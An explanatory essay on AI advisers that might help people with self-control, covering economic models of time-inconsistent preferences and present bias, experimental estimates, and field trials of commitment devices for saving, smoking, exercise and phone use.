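# AI advisers that help people with self-control

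## What is a self-control problem, and what could an AI adviser do about it?

A person has a self-control problem when they make a plan and then choose something else when the time comes, even though they have learned nothing new. For example, they resolve to save money but spend it, or they mean to be asleep by eleven but start another episode. Economists call this time inconsistency. A newer proposal for dealing with it is an AI adviser, a system that advises people, reminds them, slows them down or restricts their choices to serve their own aims.

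Suppose someone has a report to finish. Writing it would take 8 units of effort tonight and bring 10 units of benefit tomorrow. They give anything in the future 70 per cent of the weight they give the present. Yesterday the effort and the benefit both lay in the future, so working was worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4. Not working was worth zero, so they planned to work. Tonight the effort is immediate and only the benefit is discounted, so working is worth 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1. They skip it, even though the report is the same as it was yesterday.

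Not every plan fails this way. If the report were worth 12, the person would write it tonight, because 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, just above the cost of 8. If it were worth 7, they would never have planned to write it. They plan to write it and then don't only when the benefit is between 8 and about 11.4.

### Why some discounting breaks plans

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit or cost less weight the later it comes. Discounting alone does not make anyone inconsistent. What matters is the shape of the curve, and three shapes dominate the literature. For something t days away:

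- exponential discounting gives it the weight δᵗ, where delta (δ) is a fixed fraction;
- hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting;
- beta-delta discounting gives it the full weight of 1 if it happens now and β × δᵗ if it happens any later.

The person with the report is a beta-delta discounter, with beta (β) at 0.7 and delta at 1. Economists call a beta below 1 present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. Psychologists and economists have competing explanations for this extra weight.

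Writing the report takes 8 units of effort tonight and brings 10 units of benefit tomorrow, so it is worthwhile if the person values tomorrow at least 0.8 times as much as tonight. The table shows how much they valued tomorrow relative to tonight when they looked ahead yesterday, and how much they do now.

| Discounting | Ratio seen yesterday | Ratio seen tonight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | plans to work, works |
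| Exponential, δ = 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | never plans to work |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.77 | plans to work, skips |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.7, δ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | plans to work, skips |

An exponential discounter with a delta of 0.7 is very impatient, but their preferences are consistent over time. Yesterday they did not want to write the report, and today they still do not want to.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will continue to confirm it. He let the weight on a future pleasure depend on how far away it is. (A person may also value champagne more on their birthday, but that weight is tied to the date and doesn't change as the day approaches, so it causes no trouble.) When someone divides effort or money between two future dates, the choice depends on the ratio of the weights on those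 dates. Both dates draw nearer as time passes, so for every such plan to survive, the ratio must be the same at every distance. This requires the weight to fall by the same proportion with each further day, which happens only with an exponential curve. With any other curve, the person will keep some plans, like the report worth 12, but make and then drop others.

Even exponential discounting keeps a person's plans consistent only if the rate is the same for everything the person cares about. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, builds an inconsistent person out of a long-term reward and a short-term reward that fades much faster with delay. Suppose the effort of writing loses half its weight with each day of delay, and the benefit loses a quarter. Yesterday, the benefit of writing the report tonight was worth about 5.6 and the effort counted for 4, so the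 plan was worth about 1.6. Tonight the benefit is worth 7.5 and the effort counts for 8, so the plan is worth −0.5 and the person abandons it, even though both are discounted exponentially.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute

What the person does about all this depends on what they expect of themselves.

A naive person doesn't foresee that their preference will change. Yesterday they planned to work tonight, believed they would, and took no precautions. Tonight they skip the work, and if the deadline allows, they may well make the same plan for tomorrow night.

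A sophisticated person foresees the −1 and plans around it. Strotz described two ways to do this. The first, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the person will actually follow. If tonight is the only night for the report, that means giving up on it in advance and perhaps accepting a dinner invitation. The second is to use a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. A penalty for skipping the report works if it is larger than 1 unit and falls tonight. If it falls tomorrow, it must exceed about 1.43 units, because the person discounts the penalty too. Yesterday, the person would have accepted an immediate loss of up to 1.4 units in exchange for such an arrangement. Strotz himself took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although he remarked that he could have used the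 interest.

A resolute person sticks to the first plan. They write the report tonight, without any device, even though by tonight's valuation it isn't worth doing. That looks like the best of the three outcomes, but the discounting models rule it out because they assume that people do whatever they value most at the time. Strotz would not have called it rational either, because in his view the fact that a plan looked best yesterday is no reason to follow it today.

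The gap between naive and sophisticated people widens when there are several chances to do the work. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives its own example of a report, which is due within four weeks and takes up one Saturday, so the writer has to miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. Beta is one half. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. The naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. They wait twice more for the same reason and miss the best film of the month. The sophisticated person reasons backwards. They see that they would also wait on the third Saturday (8 now against half of 13 later), so waiting past the second would mean losing 13. They wait on the first Saturday and write the report on the second, losing 5.

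Self-knowledge does not always help, though. O'Donoghue and Rabin then give the person a coupon for just one of the four films, so the pleasure is immediate and waiting brings a better film. The naive person plans to wait until the fourth week but gives in and uses the coupon in the third. The sophisticated person knows they would give in during week three, and therefore in week two, so they use the coupon on the worst film in week one. An AI adviser that only warned people about their future weakness would help with the report but could lead someone with the coupon to a worse choice.

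Naivety also limits who will ask for help. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that only sophisticated people want to restrict their own later choices, because naive people don't foresee their self-control problems. They suspect that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. Whether commitment devices leave their users better off is a separate question for field experiments to answer.

### What the adviser would be for

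A person planned yesterday to work on a report tonight, but now they would rather skip it. Their current preference is what they would choose at the moment of action. Their reflective preference is what they would choose or approve after informed, unhurried thought. Yesterday's plan is evidence of the reflective preference but is not the same thing, since people also make plans in a hurry or underestimate how long the work will take. A lapse is a choice that goes against the reflective preference. If the person would, on calm reflection, approve of working tonight, then skipping is a lapse. If a friend falls ill and needs company, skipping breaks the plan but is probably not a lapse.

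The idea under examination is an AI adviser that learns both kinds of preference and helps the person act on a reconciliation of them. It would not simply serve the wish of the moment, and it would not simply enforce yesterday's plan either. It would estimate what the person wants tonight and what they would want on reflection, settle on a course that gives some weight to each, and then help them follow it, perhaps with a reminder, a question or a delay, or with a restriction that the person has agreed to. (Economists use the word more narrowly. When He and Zhou write of a person reconciling with their future selves, they mean correctly predicting what those selves will do and acting accordingly. That is consistent planning again, and on a single night it produces no report.)

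Several writers have described similar systems. AI Futures' *Voice Assistants Become Choice Assistants?* (2020) describes a hypothetical voice assistant, Alice, whose user decides on Saturday to stop binge-watching on weeknights but wants another episode on Tuesday. One version of Alice assumes that past choices fully reveal the user's preferences and starts the episode unasked. Another uses defaults and prompts to get the user to bed. Each version serves only one of the user's conflicting wishes, so neither reconciles them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, propose "guardian angels", software that runs in the background and flags in real time when someone is about to do something they might regret. The research organisation Forethought, in *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools*, says such tools aim to help people handle tricky situations in ways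 they will feel good about later.

The essay *Self control is now an engineering problem* makes a much stronger proposal. An AI aligned with the person's "future, rational self" would control 5 to 10 per cent of what the person does, using financial penalties, phone calls and messages to relatives. The essay offers thought experiments and the author's guesses about which penalties would stop him smoking, but no trial. The author is building a round-the-clock monitoring product called Overlord and acknowledges the bias.

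In the report case, an adviser would not need anything so forceful, because the person is only 1 unit short of working. If the adviser prepares an outline and cuts the effort from 8 units to 6.5, working is worth 0.7 × 10 − 6.5 = 0.5, and the person chooses to write the report. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies this kind of help formally. A present-biased agent moves through a network of tasks and may give up before the end, and a helper tries to keep it going by removing distracting tasks or adding shortcuts. A real adviser would have to find out which tasks matter and which goal the person should reach, which the helper in the model knows in advance.

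### Three difficulties

The proposal is hard to carry out because the adviser must know the two preferences, weigh them against each other, and act on the result without overriding the person.

Knowing them is hard because quite different people leave the same record. Suppose the adviser can see only that the report went unwritten. The person might have a beta of 0.7, might be steadily impatient and never have wanted to write it, or might be someone for whom the report is worth 6. Only the first has gone back on a plan. Learning from behaviour can also make matters worse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) notes that people may spend considerable time on online content of little long-term value to them, which signals to the algorithm that they want it.

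Even an adviser that knows both preferences needs a way to weigh them. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour a long-run perspective, that of an imaginary earlier moment from which every later period counts equally. From that perspective the report is worth 10 − 8 = 2, whereas tonight it is worth −1. An adviser that took a weighted average would recommend working if the long-run figure got more than a third of the weight, but the example doesn't determine what the weight should be. Strotz doubted that the question had a neutral answer. He thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so that comparing yesterday's valuation with tonight's is like comparing the happiness of two different people. Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Armstrong's post, suggests that the adviser should keep serving the aims the person has when it is built, since anyone designing a helper now would want it to serve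 their current aims. But then its advice depends on when the person sets it up. If they did so yesterday afternoon, it would hold them to their plan to write the report, but if they do so at their desk tonight, it will help them skip it.

Strotz argued that people don't bind themselves more often, useful as it would be, because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. Suppose the client calls this afternoon to postpone the project, and the benefit of finishing the report tonight drops from 10 to 5. Finishing is now worth 5 − 8 = −3 even from the long-run perspective, so skipping it is the choice the person would stand by. A lock agreed yesterday would force them to work on it anyway. An adviser that only uses persuasion could still talk them into the same mistake, because it may have a record that the document is unopened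 but none of the phone call.

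## Why do people abandon plans they made for themselves?

When someone plans to write a report and doesn't, there are several possible explanations, and they call for different kinds of help. The person may need a restriction, a firmer rule, a quieter room, or a better idea of what the report is worth to them. The explanations also differ in whom they predict will want a commitment device, which gives researchers one way to test them.

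### Selves that disagree

The beta-delta model treats a person as a series of selves, one for each day. The economists Phelps and Pollak introduced it in 1968, and David Laibson took it up in 1997. In this model, someone who planned yesterday to work on a report tonight abandons the plan because tonight's self prefers to skip it, not because they are weak or confused. Yesterday's self can influence tonight's choice only through arrangements made in advance.

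A sophisticated person will therefore pay for a commitment device (a naive one sees no need), but only if it changes what they do. If the report were worth 12, a lock that stopped them from skipping it would be worth nothing, because they would write it anyway. An adviser that accepts this model should change the choice the person faces tonight, by reducing the effort, bringing some of the reward forward or enforcing a penalty. Reminders don't help someone who remembers the report but would rather not write it.

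The beta-delta model predicts that people will have only accessible savings or only locked ones, because a saver who keeps some money within reach can still overspend from it and so won't pay extra to lock the rest away. This prediction looks wrong, since people who own houses and retirement accounts also have bank accounts, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) point out in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, following the economist Kocherlakota. The evidence is only suggestive, because people also keep cash for emergencies, which the example leaves out.

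### A planner and a doer

In Strotz's account, what a person wants changes over time, but the person never wants two conflicting things at once. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, thought this left out the struggle between conflicting wants. They modelled a person as an organisation with one planner and a new doer in each period. The planner cares about the person's whole life. Each doer controls what the person does in its period and cares only about satisfaction in that period. Thaler and Shefrin's journal version (1981) became the standard reference, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) described the model in its scientific background to Thaler's Nobel prize.

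The planner can influence the doer by imposing a rule that narrows the doer's options, or by making the doer want less, for instance through guilt. But guilt also spoils whatever the doer still enjoys. Someone who feels guilty about every evening off will skip fewer reports but enjoy their evenings less. A rule that somebody else enforces avoids this problem, so planners should want such rules even if they have to give something up to get them. Shefrin and Thaler's favourite evidence was the Christmas club, a savings scheme that for many years paid no interest, although its members could have used an ordinary savings account.

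Having a rule for everything can mean ignoring useful information. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. The owner has a scoring program that predicts defaults, and an interview adds useful information. But the officer may be lazy or dishonest, so the owner may do better to drop the interview and rely on the score. The owner can also let the program settle the clear cases and the officer decide the ones near the threshold, except for loans to the officer's friends and relatives, over which the officer has no say.

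An adviser could divide decisions in the same way. It might hold the person to a rule on ordinary weeknights and leave unusual nights to their judgement. It is hard to say in advance what counts as unusual, and Shefrin and Thaler give this as a drawback of strict rules. They also describe lighter methods. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus, payable on graduation, because the degree would bring them nothing until their playing days were over. Shefrin and Thaler also suggest that, in many cases, just keeping a record of an activity helps people do less of it.

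All this assumes that the planner is right. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. If he shops at three, he can't tell from the change in preference alone which to buy. Another man knows that hunger and the smell of the kitchen make him order more than he can eat, so he has a good reason to order by telephone beforehand. Unlike the first man, he regards his later preference as a mistake. An adviser would need to know whether the person it was helping saw the later preference that way.

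Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, argues that three decades of evidence favour a model of two conflicting systems over a model of successive rational selves. He is defending his own model, but he fairly objects that the rival model assumes people solve a demanding strategic problem quickly and without effort.

### The cost of resisting

People sometimes resist temptation and find it unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a model around this cost. A person ranks their options in two ways, by how good they are (u) and by how tempting they are (v). They choose whatever has the highest u + v. If they pass up the most tempting option, they pay a control cost equal to the difference in temptation between that option and the one they chose. The value of a set of options is therefore

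max(u + v) − max(v),

where each maximum runs over everything in the set.

In the report example, working has a u of 10 − 8 = 2 and skipping has a u of 0. Skipping is tempting because it saves 8 units of effort. Suppose the temptation is a fifth of the effort saved, so that resisting it lowers u by 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Working then leaves the person with 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. Skipping leaves them with 0, since they resist nothing. Because 0.4 is more than 0, they write the report unaided. If skipping were impossible, they would have nothing to resist and would get the full 2, so removing the option is worth 1.6 to someone who would have written the report anyway.

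A beta-delta discounter with a beta of 0.83 would also write the report, because 0.83 × 10 is about 8.3. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) use a savings example to show that the two models predict the same choices when beta equals 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on temptation (0.2 here). However, the value of a lock differs between the models.

| Weight on temptation (λ) | Matching beta | What the person does unaided | Gain from a lock if resisting is costly | Gain from a lock in the beta-delta model |
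|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | works | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | works | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 0.70 | skips | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row shows the person from the original example. For them, the strain of resisting would be about 3.4, which is more than the report is worth, so they give in.

If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, people who expect to resist temptation will want commitment too. Researchers can identify them by asking people to rank three situations in advance: having to work, having to skip, and being free to choose tonight. A person who ranks freedom in the middle expects to resist, but with effort. A person who thinks freedom is no better than having to skip expects to give in. In 2002, Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence on this question. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment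 by Toussaert, which shows that people who expect resisting to take effort may choose a smaller set of options even when they expect to resist.

An adviser that only counted finished reports would miss people who finish every report but struggle to resist temptation. To notice them, it would have to ask how hard the evening had been. It could help by removing the temptation early.

Removing one temptation may not be enough, though, because only the most tempting option matters in the formula. If the television has a pull of 1.6 and the phone a pull of 1.2, putting the phone in a drawer changes nothing, and unplugging the television lowers the strongest pull by only 0.4. In *Temptation Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the assumption behind this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. For instance, if the two pulls added up, hiding the phone would help.

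*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Levine and Fudenberg, 2006) reaches similar conclusions from a model with a long-run self and a series of short-run selves. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but doing so takes effort. The model accounts for experiments in which people resist temptation less well when their minds are busy. In the model, a person who decides how much cash to withdraw before they are near the shops saves as much as someone with no self-control problem.

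The 2006 model had a technical flaw, because adding idle moments between decisions could change its predictions. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) fixed this by letting the short-run self look slightly ahead. It also let the difficulty of self-control depend on how much of it the person has used recently. If that is right, an adviser should avoid scheduling the report for the evening of a day that required a lot of self-control.

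### Personal rules

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains how people can resist temptation without a lock or a separate planner. On his account, a person's successive selves bargain with one another through personal rules. The person treats tonight's choice as a precedent, so if they skip tonight, they expect to skip next time as well.

Suppose the same kind of report falls due every week. Writing tonight's is still worth −1 by itself, but next week's, seen from tonight, is worth 1.4. If the person believes that they will write next week's report only if they write this one, they are choosing between both reports, worth 0.4, and neither, worth 0. So they get to work. (Ainslie uses hyperbolic curves rather than beta-delta discounting, but the reasoning carries over.)

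Shefrin and Thaler describe this as a private side bet. One doughnut makes no noticeable difference to a dieter's weight, so on any given day it is worth eating. A dieter who has made a private bet never to eat doughnuts weighs the pleasure of this one against the effect of eating them for a lifetime. The bet works only if the dieter believes that eating one doughnut would endanger the whole routine. Shefrin and Thaler think this belief is often accurate, because restraint gets easier with practice and good habits break easily.

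People who can do this have less need for commitment devices provided by others. They do need a clear rule, because "no television on weeknights" is easier to enforce than "less television". An adviser could keep a record of their choices, present tonight's choice as one of a series, and settle exceptions in advance, before they have a reason to invent one.

An AI adviser could also do damage. If it tells the person that one night off doesn't matter, it may be right about that night, but it takes away the 1.4 units that were keeping them at their desk. If it tells them that one lapse ruins everything, it raises the stakes until they lapse, and after that they have nothing left to protect.

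### A patient person with poor foresight

Xavier Gabaix and the same David Laibson later proposed an explanation with no self-control problem in it at all. In Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, the person is perfectly patient but has trouble judging what future events will be worth. They imagine an event and get a noisy impression of its value, and the noise grows with distance. Since they know that the impression is unreliable, they sensibly shade it towards the average for events of that kind. If an event t days away is really worth u, and the average for its kind is μ, their estimate will typically be

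μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt),

where α compares the noise added per day with the true variation among such events. When μ is zero, this is the hyperbolic curve again, with α in place of k.

Suppose α is 0.3. Yesterday the effort was a day away and felt like 8/1.3, or about 6.15, while the benefit was two days away and felt like 10/1.6, or 6.25, so the person planned to work. Tonight the effort feels like the full 8, but the benefit is still a day away and feels like only 10/1.3, or about 7.7, so the person skips the report. An observer would attribute this to present bias, and the two choices alone could not disprove that explanation.

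This person expects to know more tonight than they did yesterday, so they don't want a lock that would stop them from using what they had learned. They lack a good estimate of the benefit. If an adviser could halve α to 0.15, the benefit would look like 8.7 and they would write the report. Any α below 0.25 would be enough. Someone who knew that the report was worth 10 could help by forcing them to write it, but telling them would work just as well. The adviser has to know more than the person does, which is easier to believe about how long a report takes than about how much the person will value having written it.

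Gabaix and Laibson note that businesses rarely sell commitment for its own sake. Website blockers and personal trainers are the usual exceptions, and few people use them. They also note that in most experiments, people show only a weak desire for commitment and will pay little or nothing for it. This evidence fits their model and naive present bias equally well.

In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people divided a piece of work between now and later. Those who had an hour to think before deciding chose more patiently, with a measured discount rate 16 percentage points lower. The beta-delta model doesn't explain this change. A planner-doer model might, if the planner needs time to overrule the doer, so the result isn't specific evidence of poor foresight. It does suggest that an adviser should try giving people time to think before it tries restricting their options.

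### How strong is present bias?

The person in the example abandons the report only if their beta is below 0.8. Whether real people are that present-biased depends heavily on the choices researchers offer them.

For a long time, researchers studied self-control mostly by offering people choices about money, such as a smaller sum today or a larger one next month. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared choices about money with choices about work, in which people allocated tedious tasks across dates, first in advance and again when the work was about to start. There was very little inconsistency over money and considerably more over work. People who showed present bias in the work study were also more likely to want a binding commitment device, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only need better forecasts.

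Later studies have mostly had similar results. Cerrone and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai and co-authors, which covers experiments where people split a budget of money or work between two dates. Studies using money often found no statistically significant present bias on average, while studies using work tended to find some.

Cerrone and colleagues then measured both in the same people. Over three days, participants recruited online chose how many transcription jobs to do at five different wages, either that day or on a later day. They also predicted some of their own later choices. All the pay arrived on the evening of the third day, so the researchers could separate the effect of when people worked from the effect of when they were paid. On average, people chose 14 per cent fewer jobs when the work was for the same day, compared with the 10 per cent gap they had predicted.

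Estimates of beta for effort were between 0.70 and 0.79, and estimates of the beta people believed they had were between 0.80 and 0.88. Estimates for money were between 0.95 and 1.09, which is indistinguishable from no bias.

With those numbers, the report's 10 units of benefit count for between 7 and 7.9 when the evening comes, less than the 8 units of effort. In advance, the person expects them to count for between 8 and 8.8. A typical participant would therefore plan to write the report and expect to do it, but would not write it when the evening came.

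However, only 47 of the 80 people in the final sample showed present bias over effort, and the rest leaned the other way, so an adviser that assumed everyone had a beta of 0.75 would be wrong about a large minority of its users. The sample was also small, and a typical day's tasks earned about 35 pence. The researchers had dropped 21 people whose answers most often broke basic rules, such as the rule that people should choose more work when wages are higher. The study had no preregistered plan, and in the simplest analysis the gap between predicted and actual bias was not statistically significant.

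The estimates could also be too low. Experimenters usually collect many decisions but carry out only one at random, as Cerrone and colleagues did, so any single choice may have no consequences. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain, as it is when someone skips a real report.

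### Other readings of the same choices

A person can reverse a choice between payments without being present-biased. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that any later payment will never arrive. They will take £10 today over £11 next week, since the £11 is worth only £9.90 to them. When both payments are in the future, the doubt applies to both, and they will choose the £11. Distrust of the experimenter thus produces exactly the same pattern as present bias with a beta of 0.9.

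Shortage of cash can have the same effect. Someone with an empty account until Friday will take £10 on Wednesday over a larger sum later, yet prefer the larger sum when both dates fall after payday. A small advance on their wages would help them more than support with willpower. Someone with plenty of cash can save, borrow and spend as they like whatever the experimenter pays them, so they should take the sum that is worth more at the going interest rate, and their choice doesn't show how they value pleasure today. Experiments that use effort instead of money avoid most of these problems because people can't borrow or save an hour of typing.

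Uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who chooses on Monday how much to do on Wednesday doesn't yet know how tired they will be, and may have a good reason to choose differently on the day. Cerrone and colleagues cite work by Strack and Taubinsky showing that when researchers record only which option a person preferred before and after, several assumptions about what the person learned in between can explain the same reversal. Measuring how strongly people prefer an option helps, so Cerrone and colleagues varied the wage. They also had everyone practise the task first, so that participants would already know how tedious it was. Participants foresaw most of the gap between working now and working later. People can't foresee a surprise, so surprises are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

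Demand for commitment is a less reliable sign of self-knowledge than the models suggest. If people who understand their own present bias want to restrict themselves, teaching people about their bias should make them want restrictions more. But Cerrone and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Carrera and co-authors in which greater self-knowledge could reduce the demand. At least some people who ask for restrictions may therefore have misjudged themselves, and an adviser should find out why they want a restriction before agreeing to enforce it.

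## Does holding people to their plans make them better off?

Economists test commitment devices by offering them to some people at random, then comparing everyone who got the offer, including those who refused it, with people who didn't. Comparing only the volunteers with everybody else would be misleading, because a smoker who asks for help may be more likely to quit anyway. These trials give fairly good evidence that commitment devices change what people do. It is harder to say whether they leave people better off, because many users fail and incur the penalty.

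### What the offers changed

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) studied a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines that clients couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so clients earned nothing extra for giving up access to their money. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) studied an account at the same bank that smokers paid into for six months. Those who then passed a urine test got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

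In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) spent four weeks paying employees of a large American company $10 for each visit to its gym. They then offered about half of these employees a contract in which they could stake their own money on not going more than 14 days without a visit during the next eight weeks. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) gave people a phone app that let them set a daily time limit for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people who reached a limit usually couldn't lift it immediately.

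| Trial | People in the trial | Take-up among those offered | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues | 1,777 bank clients | 28% opened an account | savings grew by 411 pesos (about $8) more over a year, roughly 80% of the starting balance |
| Giné and colleagues | 2,000 smokers | 11% signed | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more passed a nicotine test after a year |
| Royer and colleagues | 1,000 employees | 12% signed | 9 points more used the gym in a given week over the next two months, against 3 points for the payments alone |
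| Allcott and colleagues | about 2,000 American adults | 78% set limits that restricted them | 22 minutes a day less on six tempting apps and services, a fall of 16% |

The savings result is weaker than it looks, partly because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The bank also visited a third group of clients and encouraged them to save in their ordinary accounts, and their average savings did not differ significantly from those of clients offered the lock. Clients offered the lock were significantly more likely than the encouraged group to have increased their savings at all, by about 6 percentage points. But half of the 202 locked accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or about $2. The account apparently helped some clients a lot but many others hardly at all.

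The clients who saved seem to have liked the lock. During the year, 110 accounts reached the date their owners had chosen, and the owners of all but one locked the money up again, even though some had enough to earn more interest in another type of account. Renewing is better evidence of approval than opening the account, because by then the clients knew what the lock was like. But they may not have wanted it for self-control. Giné and colleagues point out that it could also protect savings from a spouse.

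The smoking trial's one-year test was unannounced and no money depended on it, so people had little reason to cheat or to stop smoking just for that week. But the contract can't account for the whole effect. In the largest round of the trial, 515 smokers were offered the contract and 49 signed. A year later, 9 of the 49 passed the test. If everyone who missed the test is counted as a smoker, the 515 had about 15 more passes than the control group's rate would predict, so at least 6 of the extra passes came from people who turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible, but with numbers this small, those passes could also be due to chance.

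Most of the smokers who signed also got weekly visits from a bank employee who collected their deposits. Only 4 per cent signed when they had to take the money to the bank themselves, compared with 12 per cent when the bank collected it. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits. If the visits mattered most, an adviser that checked in every week might do as much good without putting anyone's money at risk.

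The gym trial better separates the effect of the money from the effect of encouragement. Employees who weren't offered a contract got a nearly identical email that urged them to go at least once every 14 days but didn't mention staking money. Their attendance fell back almost to where it had started. Among those offered a contract, attendance over the rest of the year was about 25 per cent higher than in the control group. The American Economic Association's *When do financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (2016) reports noticeable differences 12 or 18 months later. Perhaps the contracts kept people going long enough to form a habit, or the offer gave them the idea of making rules for themselves.

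Phone limits had by far the highest take-up, probably in part because nobody lost money by setting one. Allcott and colleagues also used the surveys to help people set limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted, and expect that offering the function alone would have had a smaller effect. Still, most people kept using their limits throughout the 12 weeks. On average they would have given up $4.20 to have the function for three weeks, and they reported that their screen time had moved closer to their ideal.

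Allcott and colleagues also estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of people's use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than double the effect they measured because, in their model, using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow. The model depends on assumptions about how quickly such habits fade. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) presents results from the same experiment, which Allcott and colleagues ran in 2020, during the pandemic.

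### Who signs up

In the gym trial, employees who already exercised regularly were at least as likely to sign a commitment contract as those who didn't, although they would easily have met the target without one. The simplest models of commitment devices predict instead that the people who sign up will be those who often break their plans and know it. According to the American Economic Association's summary, employees who paid for the gym but rarely went were unlikely to sign, and they may have been the ones with most to gain.

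The regular exercisers may still have gained something. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right that resisting temptation is unpleasant, a stake could spare them some of the struggle by making staying at home less attractive. Royer and colleagues suggest something similar, but they didn't measure how hard people found it to go.

Overconfidence also seems to have led people to sign. Among employees who exercised less than they wanted to, Royer and colleagues found that those who thought they had at least an even chance of reaching their target in the coming month were about 10 percentage points more likely to sign. In the control group, nobody who had been that optimistic reached their target. Among the smokers, 74 per cent of those who signed had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who turned the contract down, but 66 per cent of those who signed failed.

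### Penalties that are too weak

Overconfident people are likely to choose a commitment device that is too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered low-income people in the Philippines an account that required regular deposits. Clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose a lot, but 55 per cent of the clients who opened an account broke their plan and lost money. The trial covered 913 households between 2011 and 2013, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary.

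John's suggested explanation is that clients set penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. The person with the report to write could easily make this mistake if they think their beta is 0.75 when it is actually 0.7. They expect working tonight to be worth 0.75 × 10 − 8 = −0.5, so they agree to a penalty of 0.6 units, payable tonight. When evening comes, working is actually worth −1, so they skip the report and pay the penalty. Without the contract, they would have skipped the report and paid nothing. A penalty of 1.1 would have got them to work, so they would not have had to pay it.

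A person who slightly misjudges their own self-control can choose a penalty too small to keep them to the plan, so a contract that could have helped them harms them instead. Gradually raising the penalty is a poor way to find the right level, because the person pays every penalty that is too small. An adviser could instead compare the person's past predictions with what they did, and suggest a penalty somewhat larger than the person seems to need. But with a larger penalty, the person also loses more when they have a good reason to break the plan.

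Failures like these are common. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, John's paper reviewed other trials and found that often more than half of the people who took up a commitment device failed to follow through. The gym contract did better, and 63 per cent of those who signed kept to it, but it required only one visit a fortnight and many of those who signed were already regulars.

Averages can hide these losses. The smokers who failed had put an average of about 277 pesos into their accounts, or between $5 and $6. That is a small amount next to the benefit of quitting smoking, so the trial could easily have done more good than harm overall. But the people who lost their deposits were not the people who quit. (Giné and colleagues add that a serious but failed attempt may make quitting later more likely, in which case some of the losers gained too.)

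### What signing up shows about what people want

Researchers have often treated demand for a commitment device as proof that people know about their present bias and want help with it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who chooses commitment?*, tested this on 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. They offered each member a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if the member went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. A member without a self-control problem has no reason to accept the condition, but 49 per cent chose it, and 64 per cent did when the target was 8 visits.

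Carrera and colleagues then offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only if the member went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, depending on the number. About half of the people who had accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, though nobody can use both to control themselves. The researchers found that members weren't simply mixing up the two offers, and that those who expected to go too often to get the money were almost as likely to accept the contract to go less.

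Their explanation is that people have trouble judging what an unfamiliar contract is worth. Suppose everyone at a gym would be $10 worse off with the condition than with the free $80, but each person's estimate is up to $20 too high or too low. If the errors are evenly spread, a quarter of the members will think the contract is worth having and sign it. Errors in the other direction don't offset this, because those members would have declined anyway. Mistakes can therefore produce a lot of apparent demand when few people have a good reason to sign. People who make larger mistakes are also more likely to sign both contracts, which fits what happened.

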